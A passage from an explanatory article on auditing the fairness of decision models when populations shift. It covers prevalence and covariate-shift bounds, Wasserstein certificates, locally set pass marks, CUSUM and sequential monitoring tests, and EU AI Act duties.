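Importance weighting and the prevalence method can also produce contradictory estimates from the same records. Suppose the auditor has no outcomes yet, the model's decision captures everything relevant in a household's records, and the share of group B selected has risen from 24 to 38 percent.

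| Group B at the new site | If only prevalence changed | If covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 29% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 89% |
| Precision | 84% | 67% |

Group A still has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a precision of 67 percent. Under the first assumption, the groups have the same true positive rate but differ by 17 points in precision. Under the second, they have the same precision but differ by 9 points in true positive rate. More unlabelled records would not show which assumption is correct, since both fit them perfectly.

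A small number of outcomes would distinguish the two cases. If the city followed a random 100 of the selected households in group B, about 84 would fall behind in the first case and 67 in the second, too large a difference to put down to chance. Unlabelled records can then make the estimates more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combined a small labelled sample with unlabelled patients from the Boston hospital to measure how well models predicted critical outcomes in each group. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, this cut the average error of the estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

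### A limit on how far the gap can grow

Without any data from the new population, an auditor can still ask how bad the gap could become if that population differs from the audited one by no more than a stated amount. Chen and colleagues prove bounds of the form

$$\text{new gap}\le\text{old gap}+\sum_g L_g B_g$$

where $B_g$ is the largest shift the auditor allows in group *g*, and $L_g$ is the most the gap can grow for each unit of that shift.

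For demographic parity when only prevalence changes, $B_g$ is the change in the group's prevalence and $L_g$ is the difference between its true and false positive rates. In the rent example, if the city allows for a 20-percentage-point rise in prevalence in group B and no change in group A, the bound is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, which equals the gap that opened.

A less certain city might allow for prevalence shifts of up to 20 points in either direction in both groups, which doubles the bound to 28 points. The gap reaches that size only if group A's prevalence falls to zero while group B's doubles. The bound does not account for the direction of the shifts, so it is loosest when prevalence rises equally in both groups and the selection rates stay equal.

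Under covariate shift, the bound uses the importance weights. With $\beta_g$ for the share of group *g* that the model selected in the audit,

$$\text{new gap}\le\text{old gap}+\sum_g\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}(w_g)}$$

The bound is loosest for a group when the model selects half its members. In the earlier example with patients under and over 65, the variance of the weights is 1. If the model selects 24 percent of each group, the bound allows the gap to grow by 85 points, which is too loose to be useful. Even if the share of older patients rose only from 20 to 24 percent in both groups, the bound would still be 8.5 points.

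Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on the census income task of Ding and colleagues, using about 1.6 million records and measuring the demographic parity gap between men and women. They applied models trained in one state to other states, and models trained on 2014 data to 2018 data from the same state. A statistical test suggested that features such as race and working hours changed more than income between states, while income changed more than the features over time. They therefore used the covariate shift bound between states and the prevalence bound between years.

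Over time, the bound was larger than the actual change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. The bound could be 10 points when the gap changed by 3, for example, which is too rough for an auditor with a tolerance of 5. Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some decision thresholds. A separate bound on the gap in true positive rates held, and was tighter for more accurate models. Chen and colleagues graph these comparisons for particular cases but don't report how often the bounds held across all pairs of states.

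Neither assumption was exactly true in the census data, so the results were approximate limits instead of guarantees. An auditor who expects both kinds of shift can't add the two bounds, because that would require knowing what the population looked like after the first change and before the second.

### Moving people across the threshold

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure shift by how far people's records would have to move for one population to look like another. This is the Wasserstein distance:

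$$W_q(P,Q)=\left(\min_{\text{pairings}}E\left[d(x,x')^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

Each pairing matches people in population *P* with people in population *Q*, and *d* is the distance between their features. With *q* = 1, the result is the average distance between matched people under the pairing that makes this average smallest. If half of a bank's applicants have debt ratios 0.02 higher than before and nothing else has changed, the result is 0.01. A larger *q* gives more weight to large distances.

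The auditor chooses a radius *δ* and looks for the largest gap in any population within that distance of the audit data. The set of these populations is called a Wasserstein ball. For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, moving someone's record matters only if it crosses the decision threshold, so the auditor calculates how far each person is from it. Because *δ* limits the total distance records can move, the auditor widens the gap most by moving the people who add most to it per unit of distance.

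Suppose an audit covers 2,000 people, including 200 patients with a disease in each of two groups, A and B, and the model catches 160 in each group. To widen the gap in group A's favour, the auditor can move a missed patient from A across the threshold or a caught patient from B back over it. Each move adds half a percentage point to the gap. With *q* = 1 and a radius of 0.002, the total budget is 2,000 × 0.002, or 4. If 40 of these patients are 0.1 from the threshold, moving them all uses the whole budget, and the worst-case gap is 20 points with the other 1,960 people unmoved.

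Small groups are harder to certify, as Ehyaei and colleagues also prove. If group B had only 20 ill people, moving one of them would change the gap by 5 points. Shrinking the ball may not help much. When some people are right at the threshold and *q* = 2, the worst-case increase is roughly proportional to *δ*^(2/3) for small radii, so dividing the radius by eight divides the increase by only four.

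The ball also excludes important changes in group size and in prevalence within each group, because Ehyaei and colleagues don't allow anyone's group or outcome to change. So the factory closure is outside the ball at any radius. The certificate covers changes in what people's records look like, which Asiaee and Aryan assume stays constant.

### What the Wasserstein guarantee covers

The audit data are only a sample, so the worst case calculated from them might understate the gap even in the population they came from. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that this is unlikely if the sample is large enough. With probability at least 1 − *σ*, the sample's worst-case gap is at least as large as the true gap in that population, provided the number of records satisfies

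$$N>\max\left(\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_0^2},\;\frac{\alpha^2}{\delta^2}\right)$$

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the family of models and on *σ*. $\rho_0$ measures how far people typically are from the threshold. Halving the radius can quadruple the number of records needed.

This theorem deals with sampling error. To also cover a new population at distance *δ*, Ehyaei and colleagues recommend a slightly larger radius of *δ* + *α*/√*N*. They present this as equivalent to another of their results, but that result limits how much the audit can exaggerate the worst case, not how much it can understate it. The recommendation may still be right, but it needs a separate proof.

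Their main experiment also tests only sampling error. They trained 10,000 models on random samples of 1,000 applications for home equity loans, and compared applicants above and below the median age. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. Every sample came from this dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether the certificate would hold for a different lender or a later year. It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to this experiment, because with 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, *α* would have to be below about 0.32, and the paper gives no value for it.

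A second experiment supports allowing some margin. Ehyaei and colleagues trained one model on each of eight datasets and measured each model's fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. The results varied widely, especially for the home equity loans, even though the model and the population stayed the same.

### Who chooses the size of the shift

Both kinds of bound require an assumption about how different the new population might be, and neither paper offers a general way to choose it. Chen and colleagues take the limits as given. Ehyaei and colleagues use radii of 0.01 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix's list of settings, but give no data on how much loan applicants differ from place to place. The meaning of a radius also depends on the units. Unless the auditor rescales the features first, recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes the same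 change in income numerically a thousand times larger.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives methods for estimating the size of a shift from samples. But measuring a change in how outcomes relate to features requires outcomes from the new population, and an auditor who has those can measure the fairness gap directly. For demographic parity, the auditor can measure the gap from unlabelled records, so the bound is unnecessary.

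An auditor can sometimes use a model of people's behaviour to estimate or bound a gap. In an example from Chen and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people just below the cutoff try to raise theirs. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the only people who try are members of one group who score within 0.1 below it, with those closest most likely to succeed. If half of them succeed, that group's selection rate rises by 5 points. The general covariate shift bound gives 12.9 points. The paper's simplified formula for this case omits the square root and gives 1.7 points, which is less than the actual change, so an auditor should use the general bound.

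It is often more practical to start from the largest acceptable gap and calculate how large a shift would produce it. If the city accepts a difference of 5 points in selection rates, group B's prevalence can rise by 5/0.7, or about 7 points, while group A's stays the same. City officials can compare that with how much rent arrears changed in past recessions or when other large employers closed. A hospital could do the same with local figures on how common a disease is in each group.

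A Wasserstein radius has no such everyday counterpart. A vendor could measure the distances between the hospitals it already serves and check whether the certificate holds at the largest of them. That would base the radius on real differences, although the next hospital might be further away, and the certificate still wouldn't cover changes in prevalence. If the worst case exceeds the tolerance, the hospital learns only that the audit can't rule out an unacceptable gap. The knapsack calculation identifies the patients nearest the threshold who would widen the gap most, so the hospital could start by checking the model's decisions for patients like them.

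## Setting the pass mark locally and testing again after deployment

A hospital that has outcomes for its own patients can measure the gap instead of estimating or bounding it. It still has to decide how large a gap counts as a failure and how often to repeat the test.

### A pass mark for one place

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which catches 80 percent of cases in both groups. Each hospital fails a model if the measured gap between groups is above 10 points, but one audits 50 cases per group and the other 500. Chance alone produces a failing gap in about 17 percent of audits at the first hospital and almost never at the second. The hospitals can agree on the largest gap they will tolerate, but the size of measured gap that counts as evidence of a real one depends on local data.

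*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, by Jafta and colleagues at the University of Pretoria, shows that the pass mark can also depend on geography. The paper proposes a six-step audit for decisions such as loans, where refusals may cluster in certain neighbourhoods.

1. The regulator, with experts and the people affected, decides which features make two applicants comparable. The auditor will later remove the part of each feature that location explains.
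2. Before anyone examines the outcomes, the regulator decides how much regional variation in outcomes a fair system may show.
3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and how the features vary by location, without using the outcomes.
4. The auditor compares people with similar features and calculates a disparity score.
5. The auditor simulates a fair system in the same city hundreds of times and checks whether the real score is unusually high.
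6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the earlier choices and the scores a fair system would produce.

The score in step 4 is

$$T=\frac{\sum w_{ij}\,|\pi_i-\pi_j|\,\Delta_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}}$$

For each pair of people, $w_{ij}$ measures how similar they are. For each person, $\pi$ is the chance that a resident of their area belongs to the protected group. $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 if only the person in the area with the higher $\pi$ gets the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise. The auditor recalculates *T* many times to allow for uncertainty in the map and uses a value near the bottom of the resulting range.

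A fair system doesn't score zero. If a lender refuses each applicant with a probability of 30 percent, then in 21 percent of pairs it refuses only the person in the area with the higher $\pi$. Regional differences add to this score in some cities. For example, a district that has lost jobs may happen to house many members of the protected group in one city and few in another.

Jafta and colleagues chose two simulated cities to illustrate the problem.

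| | City A, fair system | City B, unfair system |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Threshold borrowed from other cities | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |

They also simulated about 500 cities of each kind, with 800 residents each. They set the borrowed threshold to flag 5 percent of fair cities without regional clustering, then applied it to cities where outcomes did cluster for legitimate reasons.

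| | Fair cities flagged, borrowed threshold | Fair cities flagged, local threshold | Unfair cities flagged, borrowed threshold | Unfair cities flagged, local threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor knows the true map and features | 21.0% | 6.2% | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Auditor estimates them | 9.2% | 3.4% | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The second row reflects a real auditor's situation. There, the local threshold brings false alarms below the intended 5 percent but detects slightly fewer unfair systems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cities have a system as unfair as the simulated ones. The borrowed threshold would flag 27 of those systems and 83 fair ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The local threshold would flag 22 unfair systems and 31 fair ones, so about two fifths of its flags would be correct. With either threshold, the audit misses most of the unfair systems, and Jafta and colleagues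 warn that a pass is weak evidence of fairness.

Auditing more people doesn't make a pass mark set elsewhere reliable. When the number of residents audited rose from 400 to 1,600, chance variation in the score within a city halved, but the differences in score between fair cities hardly shrank.

The regulator's choice in step 2 has a large effect. When the auditor knew the true map and allowed no regional variation, the audit flagged 15.9 percent of fair cities. Allowing variation on a scale of about half the city's width reduced that to 4.4 percent, and the audit caught 46.6 percent of unfair cities. On a scale of a quarter of the width, it caught only 14.6 percent. A regulator could therefore clear most unfair systems by treating fine regional differences as legitimate. Outcome data can't show which differences are legitimate, since a district where recent job losses led to many refusals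 can look the same as one where past discrimination did. Jafta and colleagues recommend fixing the scale in advance and also reporting the verdict for slightly coarser and finer scales.

All this evidence comes from simulations in which unfairness works through neighbourhoods. If a lender treated two neighbours differently because of their race, the score would not rise.

### Adding up small deviations

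A local audit can also go out of date, as Davis and colleagues found with surgical risk models at veterans' hospitals. An alarm that judges each month separately can miss a small, lasting change. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the deviations instead:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+g_t-g_0-k)$$

Here $g_t$ is the latest gap, $g_0$ is the expected or tolerated gap, and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit $h$.

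*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* sets the tolerated demographic parity gap at 10 points, with an allowance of 1 point and a limit of 10. The following calculation uses invented monthly gaps.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in points | 8 | 13 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The alarm goes off in month 7, although the gap never exceeded 15 points. A gap that stayed at exactly 11 points would never trigger it.

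The study applied this rule to 21 models that it had adjusted for demographic parity, and simulated a drift in which each gap returned 60 percent of the way to its original size. The monitor flagged nine models within two readings because the adjustment had never brought their gaps down to 10 points. Seven or eight readings into the drift, it flagged five more. It never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 1 point to about 13, but too late in the simulation to set off the alarm. The study gives no false alarm rate, which a hospital would need before relying on such a monitor.

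In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that detects suspicious findings in mammograms. They simulated 200 batches of 1,000 images from a collection at Emory University. Halfway through, they raised the share of images from patients aged 80 or over, for whom the model misses more findings, by 30 percentage points. The monitoring alarm went off after two batches, with four false alarms. When they instead raised the share of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, it went off after one batch, with one false alarm.

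These delays are probably optimistic. The share of patients aged 80 or over jumped from about 5 to 35 percent between one batch and the next, which would be extraordinary in a real clinic. The collection also has only 67 positive images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so the simulation reused them. More importantly, Kundu and colleagues tracked the model's overall true positive rate, which fell because the mix of patients changed. The model's performance within each group stayed the same, so a monitor of the gap between groups would have detected no change.

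Roy and colleagues used synthetic patients to monitor the gap in error rates between patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and patients with commercial insurance. They measured the gap in windows of 1,200 patients. Partway through each run, they made the model miss many more cases in the first group. They did 48 runs, one for each of 16 diseases in each of three simulated populations. They set the alarm limit as a multiple of the gap's standard deviation before the change.

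| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 |

At the middle setting, the model scored an average of about 3,000 patients before the alarm went off, excluding eight runs in which it never did.

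All 27 false alarms at this setting came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm limit tuned in one place may therefore fail elsewhere, as a pass mark can. Three populations are too few to show how common this is. The 27 false alarms also came from only five runs, so they are probably a few long episodes counted repeatedly.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

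Repeated testing creates false alarms. If a hospital runs a separate 5 percent significance test on each month's patients, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when there is no real gap. Testing all the data collected so far each time lowers this risk, but ten evenly spaced tests still give a false alarm about 19 percent of the time. CUSUM will also raise a false alarm eventually, so its users choose a limit based on the average time between false alarms. In the study by Roy and colleagues, that average was 21 windows at the middle setting.

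Some sequential tests keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5 percent however often the auditor checks the results. One such test works like a series of bets. The auditor pairs each new case from group A with one from group B and ignores pairs in which the model caught both cases or missed both. If the two groups have equal true positive rates, the caught case in each remaining pair is equally likely to come from either group.

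The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and always bets a fifth of it that the next pair will favour A. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. Without a gap the bets are fair, and a result known as Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

$$P(\text{the money ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the auditor declares a gap if the money reaches 20 units. This typically takes about 95 pairs of cases if the true positive rates are 80 and 60 percent, and about 240 if they are 80 and 70 percent. To look for gaps in either direction, the auditor can run a second series of bets on B and raise both limits to 40.

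The guarantee makes the test slower to detect a late change. After 200 informative pairs without a gap, the auditor typically has less than 0.02 units left. A new 20-point gap then takes about 99 informative pairs to detect, compared with 42 at the start. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero. The betting test is better for establishing whether a model has been unfair since launch, and CUSUM is better for detecting when a fair model has become unfair.

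### Late outcomes, missing records and small sites

An auditor who monitors error rates has to wait for outcomes. The Stanford model of prolonged opioid use, for example, needs 180 days of follow-up. At a hospital with 1,200 such patients a month, this would extend a delay of 2.5 windows to more than eight months. The auditor can't shorten the wait by counting outcomes as they arrive, because a death or a loan default is known at once, while survival or repayment is certain only after everyone in the cohort has completed the same follow-up.

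Using a model can also change the outcomes used to audit it. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would die without extra care, and misses another 20 who will die. Its true positive rate is 75 percent in both groups. Extra care then saves 30 of the flagged patients in A and 10 in B. In the records, the model now appears to have caught 30 of 50 deaths in A (60 percent) and 50 of 70 in B (71 percent). An auditor could conclude that the model serves A worse, even though it helped save more patients in A.

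Roy and colleagues note that real records often lack group membership or code it badly. This matters more in repeated audits, because a clinic that starts recording ethnicity for more of its patients can change the measured gap even if the model stays the same.

Small sites may have too few patients to reliably detect a gap between groups. In a simulation by Roy and colleagues, a test detected a true 5-point gap 15 percent of the time with 1,000 patients per group and 73 percent of the time with 8,000 per group. If a radiologist needs five minutes per image, labelling 8,000 images for each of two groups takes more than 1,300 hours.

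A hospital can combine its own result with the average from other hospitals instead of pooling all their patients. Suppose the average gap in a network of hospitals is 4 points, and the true gaps vary around it with a standard deviation of 4. A small hospital measures a gap of 15 points, with a standard error of 8. A standard statistical model gives the local result a weight of 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2, and estimates the hospital's gap at 4 + 0.2 × 11, or 6.2 points. This protects the hospital from overreacting to noise, but if its gap really is 15 points, the estimate is less than half the true size.

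### What regulators and statisticians ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data that developers use to train and test a high-risk system to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where organisations will use it, as far as its purpose requires. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to monitor the system's performance after release. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions.

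As of December 2026, the rules in Articles 10 and 26 do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules that define high-risk systems start on the same dates, so the monitoring duty has little practical effect before then. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, the one on quality management.

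A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Selling the system to a hospital with very different patients doesn't change the design, so it wouldn't trigger the duty to use suitable data.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers test on data that represent the intended patients, report results by subgroup and plan how to monitor performance. Separate guidance lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for planned changes, including changes for a single clinical site. These documents make recommendations to manufacturers and don't require hospitals to run fairness audits. New York's hiring law requires a new audit every year but lets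 employers pool their data.

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics*, published in March 2026, has no legal force but addresses the problem more directly. As Jafta and colleagues describe it, the society wants evidence of how high-stakes systems perform under distribution shift, and wants public bodies to report their assumptions about the populations involved. It also argues that regulators need the statistical expertise to judge such evidence. Jafta and colleagues would apply the same standard to audits, so that anyone who borrows a threshold from another population has to justify it.

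### Who should run the audit

The organisation that uses a model has the outcome data and usually the group records, so it is well placed to take the measurements. The developer knows the model better and can compare many sites, but it rarely sees what happens to the people the model scores.

The amended AI Act is another reason to keep the work local. Its new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias. An organisation relying on the article may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. A hospital relying on it therefore couldn't send its patients' ethnicity to the vendor, but it could run the vendor's audit software itself and return only totals for each group, provided the totals are large enough that no one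 can be identified.

Under this arrangement, the vendor and the hospital take the measurements, and both may want the model to pass, since the vendor wants to sell it and the hospital has already paid for it. A regulator or independent auditor should therefore approve the tolerance, the groups and the alarm limit before the first results arrive.
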